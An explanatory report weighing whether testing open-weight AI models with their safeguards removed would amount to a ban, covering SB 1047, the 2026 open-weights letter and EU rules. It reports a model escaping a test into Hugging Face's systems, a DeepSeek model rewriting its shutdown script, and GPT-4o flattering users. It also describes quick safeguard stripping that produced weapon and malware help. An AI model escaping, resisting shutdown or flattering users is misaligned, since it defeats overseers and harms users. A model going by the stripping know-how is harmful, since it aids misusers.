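# Would requiring AI models to be tested with their safeguards removed amount to a ban on open weights?

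## What is a safeguards-removed assessment, and why is it proposed for open weights?

A safeguards-removed assessment measures an AI model's dangerous abilities after testers have removed its safety features. The testers first undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and often train it further on the harmful task itself. They then measure how much real help it gives with tasks such as breaking into a computer network or working with a dangerous pathogen. The result is an estimate of how useful the model would be to a capable person who meant to misuse it. Researchers and government bodies propose the test above all for models that the public can download, because anyone who downloads a model can make the same changes to it.

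A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a file of billions of numbers, which developers call its weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model on a vast set of examples, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company that made it.

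A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it only through an app, a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download, run and modify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access. At one of them, customers can fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own data, without having the weights. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the label is loose because developers usually keep their training data and code private, as Hall noted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

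Companies and researchers have good reasons to want open-weight models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, Bengio and colleagues point out, and a published one lets people without that money adapt it to a neglected language or run it on their own machines without handing over private data. Hall describes a case from summer 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The signatories of an open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 argue more broadly that open weights widen opportunity and strengthen competition. A rule that kept capable models from being published would lose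 these benefits, whatever harm it prevented.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Developers protect their models in two ways, and the case for the assessment depends on the difference between them.

Model-level safeguards are behaviors trained into the weights, chiefly refusing harmful requests, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. Whoever hosts the model applies service-level safeguards, which are not part of the download. These include filters on questions and answers, monitoring by staff and software for misuse, and the power to ban accounts.

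Service-level safeguards can greatly change how a model behaves. In late November 2026 the research organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters switched on. Someone running the same model at home gets the 40% rate unless they install their own filters.

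Some developers publish filters alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, considers this worthwhile because the filters guard against accidents, hold back unsophisticated users and give honest companies a safeguard to build into their products. But the filters don't stop a user who leaves them off.

The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, and for these the difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Users also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. Some have even weakened a closed model's refusals through its developer's own fine-tuning service, as the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, acknowledged in a 2024 report on open weights. But a closed model's developer can detect this, fix the weakness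 and close the account. Someone who has the weights can change the model itself in private, and the change lasts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. On their view, a developer can at most make this burdensome. Tamper resistance is the term for how much effort it takes.

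Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is mostly easy at present. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, used publicly available software to remove them from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes, as Curry reported in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (2026). Both models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal credit card data, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse. The testers could not try this on the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose weights are private.

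Many other people have done what the *Financial Times* did. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the work once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and now takes a laptop costing about 400 dollars. Schwartz sells AI security, so his claim deserves some caution, but the growing number of stripped models is consistent with it. Some companies also sell such models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) described a Palo Alto startup that openly sells models built not to refuse. Its latest was a version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released only weeks before.

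The *Financial Times* test showed that refusals can be removed, but not that the resulting answers were any good. A model that gives useless instructions for a weapon poses little danger. Refusal training mostly affects whether a model answers, not what it is able to do. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer stop people from undoing that training, and what remains is whatever the model is able to do.

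A safeguards-removed assessment is meant to measure what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. Testers imitate a misuser through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to strip refusals or increase harmful skill. An ordinary safety test, run on the model as released, would count a refusal in the model's favor. Trying to bring out everything the model can do is called elicitation. The testers then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a government's rule calls for some action. It is hard to know whether laboratory testers can match a determined attacker.

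### Why a release is final

If a developer finds a fault in a closed model, it can fix it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button". OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had turned out to have a serious fault, OpenAI could have done little more than release a better one and ask people to switch.

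Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that stopping downloads can at least slow a model's spread. Takedown requests may also be more useful for very large models, because the NTIA observed that people are more likely to run these in commercial data centres, which can receive such requests, than on their own machines. None of these measures stops a motivated person who already has a copy. People can also share copies without a hosting website. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

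The developer also can't see what happens next, because the model runs on other people's machines, doesn't need the internet, and sends back no logs. Evidence of misuse is therefore thin and second-hand. Michigan Public cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls and got a recommendation for software that removes safeguards. Such reports show that some people are trying to misuse models, but give little indication of how often they try or succeed.

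A company that sells access to a closed model can therefore correct problems after release, but one that publishes weights can't take them back and has to find any problems beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models should run the usual tests for closed models and additional ones, because bad actors can remove the protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, says that the worst-case assessment of an open model has to include its harms under malicious fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute calls that kind of testing "a crucial step".

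The same model can therefore be safe enough to offer as a closed service but too risky to release with open weights. If a model is worryingly good at hacking, its developer might still reasonably offer it as a closed service, because filters, monitoring and bans reduce the residual risk, which is the risk left after accounting for the safeguards that will still work. If the developer publishes the weights, those safeguards no longer count, and the residual risk rises close to the level implied by the model's raw ability.

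Some people would judge the same result by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. An open model that is good at hacking adds little risk if an equally good one has been online for a year. The NTIA adopted this approach in 2024 but warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

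### Four meanings of "standard"

People who argue about making this test "the standard" for open models may mean any of four different things, and much of their disagreement comes from switching between those meanings.

The mildest requirement would be a duty to run the test. The statements by Bengio and colleagues and by the UK AI Security Institute come closest to this. Both say developers should find out what a model can do without its safeguards before they publish it. Neither gives a score at which a developer must hold a model back, although the Institute lists withholding the weights of high-risk models as one available defence.

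A duty to publish the result goes a step further. OpenAI published its results voluntarily in 2025, reporting that maliciously fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high capability. Publication lets outsiders check the result and perhaps object to it. This may embarrass a company into delaying a release, but it doesn't stop the company from going ahead.

Then there is the release condition, a rule that the weights may go out only if the model meets a stated test result. A company can impose one on itself, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most widely used open models, did so on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, described the policy for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek's reasoning starts from the fact that its service-side guardrails do not accompany the weights. Every model it means to publish must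 therefore go through tests without them in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek then sorts the model by how it compares with others:

- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available can go out after the ordinary safety evaluation.
- A model that equals or beats the strongest open one, but falls short of the best closed models, needs extra analysis, strict mitigations and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
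- A model level with the best closed ones can go out only if the evaluation shows a sufficient margin between its residual risk and DeepSeek's red lines.

ChinaTechNews adds that approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights. DeepSeek's test, as 刘 describes it, is also milder than a full safeguards-removed assessment, because testing without service-side guardrails leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. The *Financial Times* and Alice removed such refusals in minutes. A company can also rewrite its own condition, and 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments of this sort will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

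The strongest meaning is a legal power to block release, under which a public authority could forbid a developer to publish weights because of the test results. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing the release of weights should include the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A law could also work indirectly, by making the conditions a company has voluntarily set for itself legally enforceable.

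A testing requirement could amount to a ban mainly if it sets conditions for release or gives someone the legal power to block it. A developer that only has to run the test, or run it and publish the result, can still release the weights however bad the result is. That duty may take money and time, which could matter a good deal to a small laboratory, but it is not a ban. The number of models that would get a bad result matters only if developers must then withhold the weights.

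Critics argue that nearly every capable open model would fail such a test, so requiring a pass before release would effectively ban capable open models. Defenders respond that the rule would restrict only models whose own abilities are dangerous, and that developers could still publish the rest.

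## Who says such a standard would be a ban, and who denies it?

The claim that safety rules amount to a ban on open models became common in California in 2024, during a fight over a bill that would have required developers to consider what others could do to a model after release. It returned in July 2026, when a Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American ones and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions. People used the word "ban" for quite different proposals in the two disputes, and most of those using it in 2026 were not talking about tests.

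### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over 100 million dollars to train, and some large modifications of them. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and, before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least 500 million dollars of damage to critical infrastructure. Harm from information an ordinary person could get elsewhere did not count.

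The bill came close to requiring developers to test models with their safeguards removed. Developers had to describe how their tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. But the testing procedure was also to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", and lawyers could have disputed what that phrase required. The bill also prohibited developers from making a model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or certain modified copies of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

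Much of the early criticism was about a different requirement, that developers be able to shut a model down, which they can't do to a copy on a stranger's computer. The startup investor Y Combinator warned of "a de facto ban on open-source AI development" in a protest letter backed by over 140 tech companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* was more careful. It granted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. "The natural response from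 developers will be to stop releasing open-source models", she wrote. She was predicting how companies would respond to the law, and they could respond that way even if no official ever blocked a release.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, came closer to this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers responsible for the bombs, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He argued that developers of open models can't ensure that nobody will adapt their models to do harm, because they have no known defense against fine-tuning that removes safety training. Ng acknowledged that people also jailbreak closed models. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models.

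Three organisations at the center of open AI development objected to the testing rules themselves. On 8 August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models) and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill would make developers certify outcomes that are "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They asked him to reconsider the duty to identify tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, especially for copies that other people had modified. They did not call the bill a ban, and they said they supported its goals. The final text partly met their request by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

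The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued on 2 August that the bill favored closed models over open ones. Wiener had said that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's control. Among other points, the firm replied that the text put this limit on modified copies but not on the original model. The firm was right about the June draft, and the final version includes the missing words, "controlled by a developer".

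Wiener denied at least twice that the bill would ban open source. In May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he answered the charge with "Absolutely not". He wrote that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. The few who trained extremely powerful models would have to test them for a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities and, if they found one, install reasonable safeguards. He did not expect the models of the day to have such capabilities, and thought the next generation probably would not either. He also said he had rejected requiring developers to get a license before release. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he said the claim that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases was false, and that no publicly released model had yet reached the bill's computing threshold.

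Neither letter deals with the hardest case, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model whose weights it wants to publish. The developer's filters and account bans would not apply to people running the weights themselves. Wiener did not say what safeguards would count as reasonable instead, but he stressed that developers had to reduce the risk, not eliminate it.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) saw part of this problem. In their analysis of 18 June, they defended the bill, arguing that it would create no licensing regime and would prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases. But under the draft, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it originally. The staff questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety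 over that range, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible". They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They estimated from OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many.

The same committee also made the release condition firmer. The earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk, which the staff thought arguably meant only that they should try not to. The amendment prohibited such releases. Wiener had written in May that the bill did not ban the deployment of any models, and that was harder to maintain after June. Developers would still make the first judgment, and no official would approve releases in advance, but releasing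 a model that was too dangerous would break the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his objection that the bill targeted only large and expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security". *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the veto message in full, and the message never mentions open source. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe the stated reason and suspected industry lobbying. Whatever Newsom's motive, the veto is not evidence that he accepted the claim that the bill would ban open weights.

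### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 and said the weights would follow on 27 July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Within days there were reports that the US government might act against it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was showing signs it might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that parts of it had previously tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that the options since 2025 had included sanctions against Chinese laboratories, official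 security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies hosting Chinese models meet security rules and hold them responsible for any harm. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reported, citing the *New York Times*, that after an outcry from Silicon Valley the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive.

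These measures mostly depended on who had made a model, not on how it performed in a test. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by 24 July the administration was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* states flatly that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported a contrary claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for such a ban, but it came from one unnamed source close to the administration, which is thin support for so serious a charge.

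The industry answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The version published by Nvidia (2026), dated 24 July, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, along with Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that had fought SB 1047. Google and OpenAI, which had at first stayed out, signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. By then EleutherAI and Interconnects AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's publication, had also signed.

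The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them, but they oppose prohibiting them. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that openness lets more people find and fix faults. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas.

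The letter contains nothing about testing models with their safeguards removed or about mandatory tests before release. Its signatories mention evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) only as things that openness makes easier. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which someone could cite against any rule that acts on a laboratory result before harm has occurred, but they don't spell this out and may well disagree among themselves. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had already run malicious fine-tuning on its own open model and published the results. Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI had argued in detail in 2024 about tests that cover modified copies, but the letter they signed in 2026 leaves the subject out. Signing the letter is therefore good evidence that an organization opposes a ban, but weak evidence of its view on safeguards-removed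 assessments.

### Amodei's post and the reply to it

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

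Amodei's main reason for the third request was the risk of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models whose own behavior is unsafe. He said open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, partly because guardrails are hard to apply to them. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a weapon out of a virus, while a vaccine or other defense would take years. But he wanted tests to settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he pointed to research on new training methods that might make open models safer. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, and said testing would work only if it were global and included China.

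In the body of the post, Amodei does not say whether testers should remove an open model's safeguards first. His remark about guardrails suggests that he would have to want this, since a test of the model as released would miss the risk he describes, but that is an inference. He also does not say what should happen to a model that does badly. His words would fit either a rule requiring the developer to run the test and publish the result or a rule forbidding the release. He can sincerely deny wanting a ban on open weights "as a category" and still favor a rule that keeps the most capable open models unpublished.

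Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic had proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft, to screen advanced models before release. That sounds like a condition for release. The version of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed was milder. It required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, with civil penalties for noncompliance, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The federal testing framework of August 2026 was voluntary and left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

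Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, replied sharply two days after the post. The full headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes them good. He mainly objected to the crackdown on distillation, which smaller developers use to build strong models cheaply. If tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, he argued, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and serves only to "kneecap cheaper competition". But Amodei supports the crackdown mostly because he worries that China's government will catch up with the American frontier, so Masnick's objection holds only if safety testing is the whole purpose.

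Masnick was less hostile to testing itself. He acknowledged that there are legitimate reasons for it and that it would apply to Anthropic's Claude as well as to everyone else's models. He worried that legally required safety testing becomes expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He did not argue that capable open models would fail, nor did he discuss testing models with their safeguards removed. "Ban" in his headline means taking away the conditions under which good open models get made. This argument about cost and competition would apply even to a test that every open model passed.

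The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, which says it uses both open and closed models, takes a position between the two. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the firm accepts that Anthropic has not called for a ban, and describes testing above a capability threshold, with smaller developers exempt, as "the right structure". But its lawyers expect a well-funded laboratory to absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, and they think AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

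### Regulatory capture, and who stands to gain

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has made the harshest accusation, that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. On the All-In podcast of 27 March 2026, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" under which "you have to go to Washington to get permission to release new models", as quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026). In July, the day after Kimi K3 came out, he warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture". He repeated the charge in August, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarised it as a claim that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would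 remove competition from startups and open-source models.

Sacks is right that Anthropic has a financial stake. It sells access to closed models and has published no open-weight ones. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Free models that are nearly as good threaten that business, and Amodei wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. But Sacks hasn't shown that this stake explains Anthropic's policy. Amodei opposed the ban that would have helped his company most directly, and the testing he asks for would also bind Anthropic.

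The other side has interests at least as large. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models from any developer, and Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open weights could raise those sales. Andreessen Horowitz described itself in its SB 1047 letter as a leading investor in open-source AI developers, with holdings in nearly 100 AI firms. Hugging Face's whole business depends on people sharing models. Many of the other signatories are startups and software companies that would gain from building on cheap models they can run themselves.

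The positions of OpenAI and Google are harder to determine, because they signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, earn their money from closed models. OpenAI had also warned against distillation, which the letter defends as a widely used technique while accepting that unlawful copying calls for targeted legal remedies. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson also asked for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, but didn't explain how this would work for open ones. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since nothing in the letter rules out such a framework.

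### Those who would require a pass

Some people do say they want release to depend on a test result. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, argues that the government should test all models, before and after release, for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. Access to the American market, including for Chinese open-weight models, could then depend on passing. The title presents this as the alternative to a ban, which it is for models that pass, but models that fail would be off the American market.

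Safety researchers and campaigners had taken a similar position on SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was among the bill's sponsors, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, endorsed it, according to Wiener. The bill barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, whether open or closed, and allowed the release of all others.

Mowshowitz went further than Wiener about what this means for open weights. He rejected Ng's view that safety belongs to applications and not to models, because a capable model can quickly serve almost any purpose, and a developer who opens the weights has "zero control" over which. He argued that punishing people afterwards for misusing a catastrophically dangerous model would not work, since hackers, terrorists and rival states would ignore the law. He described the bill as concerned only with whether a model is "safe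 to release in general". He did not ask for a ban on open weights as such, but his argument leaves no safe way to publish the weights of a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, and for models of that kind he would probably agree with the critics that the standard is a ban.

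## Does any current law or guideline impose the standard, and can it stop a release?

No law in the European Union or the United States yet requires every open-weight developer to test its model with the safeguards removed and to keep the weights private if the result is bad. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary Code of Practice whose signatories must measure what a capable misuser could do with their most advanced models and hold back any model whose risks they find unacceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also restrict or withdraw a model, whether or not its developer signed the code.

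American state laws make the largest developers publish safety documents, but give no official the power to stop a release. The federal government runs a voluntary review that reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Senators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

| Instrument | Must developers assess the model as if its safeguards were gone? | Is there a threshold? | What happens if a model crosses it? |
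|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law, enforceable since August 2026) | Not in so many words; it requires adversarial testing | 10^25 computing operations, which triggers duties; no set level of danger | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Very nearly | Yes, but each developer sets its own | The developer may not release until it finds the risk acceptable |
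| NIST AI 800-1 (US draft guideline, voluntary) | It advises them to allow for people getting around safeguards | Each developer sets its own | It advises the developer to hold back |
| US federal review of August 2026 (voluntary) | Unpublished; American open models reportedly exempt | Unpublished | Nothing, for exempt models |
| California SB 53 (law) | No | Each large developer sets its own | The developer must follow its own published framework |
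| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (laws, from January 2027) | No express duty | Mainly the developer's own | Disclosure and penalties, plus audits in Illinois |
| US Senate draft of September 2026 (no published text) | Unknown | "Most advanced" models; details unknown | The government could block a release |

### The AI Act and its exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

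That figure measures how much computing went into a model, so a fairly harmless model can exceed it. Exceeding it brings duties but does not itself stop a release. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Their statement accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In it, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the figure within a few years, and they asked the Commission to update it and consider thresholds based on capability. If the Commission leaves the figure unchanged, open models of middling ability will come under rules written for the most advanced models.

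Open-source developers get a narrow exemption. According to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it covers developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Some open-weight models probably don't qualify because their licenses forbid certain uses.

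The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, that openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer of such a model from the law's obligations. The developer of a frontier open-weight model therefore has the same legal duties as the developer of a closed one.

The first of those duties, set out on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to an analysis of the Code by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University (CSET (2025)). The analysis calls the Act relatively vague about how to do any of this. A developer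 could take "adversarial testing" to mean only trying some clever prompts on the model as released.

### What signatories of the Code must test

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail. Meta declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. Article 53 lets companies rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume a company is complying with the Act, for formal European standards. CSET, however, says that signing the Code brings this presumption. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't free a company from the duties, but it leaves the company to work out how much testing is enough.

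The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and it lists fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing time among the methods. Their testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in each scenario they examine. For an open-weight model, a realistic scenario would include a criminal group that downloads the weights and trains the refusals away, so the testers would have to do at least as much.

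Other provisions push in the same direction:

- Evaluation teams get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without having learned to refuse.
- They need enough staff and engineering support to find and fix refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. The drafters consider 20 business days a suitable period for most evaluations.
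- The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.
- The word "model" in the Code generally includes the most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards.

Together these provisions come very close to requiring a safeguards-removed assessment. However, the Code's drafters mention the helpful-only version with the words "if it exists", so a company that never made one may not have to. The elicitation rule partly closes this gap, since a misuser could make one. The Code also does not specify how long, or on what data, testers should fine-tune a model for a harmful task. Testers must match what misusers could do, so somebody has to judge how skilled those misusers are.

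Signatories must also test the safeguards themselves, including against fine-tuning attacks, and must test a safeguard more deeply the more the release decision relies on it. A developer that calls its model safe because the model refuses dangerous requests must therefore test those refusals thoroughly. If the developer instead relies on the model knowing little about weapons, it has less need to test refusals but must be confident that its capability tests did not miss anything.

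### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

The Code lets each signatory decide how much capability is too much. For each systemic risk, the signatory defines "tiers", or capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company then explains which risks it will accept and why. Every signatory has to cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are nearly the same as the four areas in DeepSeek's policy.

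The Code's drafters thus avoided imposing a single official limit, but this lets two companies draw different lines for the same model. *Beyond the Binary*, a report published in the same month as the Code by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, criticizes such differences. It describes a market in which one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Tiers that companies choose themselves make these differences easier for the regulator to see but don't remove them.

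Companies must define their tiers in advance, which CSET sees as an important protection against adjusting them to suit a model they are about to release. The protection is only partial, because signatories can update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and give the AI Office access within five business days. A company could therefore loosen a tier before a release, although it would have to explain the change to the regulator. The public might never see the details, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

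Signatories set their own risk limits, but those limits then become a condition of release. A signatory may proceed with a release only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and assess the model again, and where necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The condition is harder to meet for open weights, even though the Code has no separate release rule for them. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory must leave a safety margin in case people circumvent or deactivate its safeguards. Those safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the signatory plans to release the model. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of risk.

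Suppose a model with its refusals trained away would give a novice serious help with a dangerous pathogen, and the developer's own framework calls for strong safeguards at that level. If the developer keeps the model closed, it can count the service-level safeguards it has tested toward that requirement. If it plans to publish the weights, those safeguards don't count, so it would have to weaken the dangerous ability itself, limit access to vetted users, or keep the weights private for now. The drafters list the last two as examples of safety measures.

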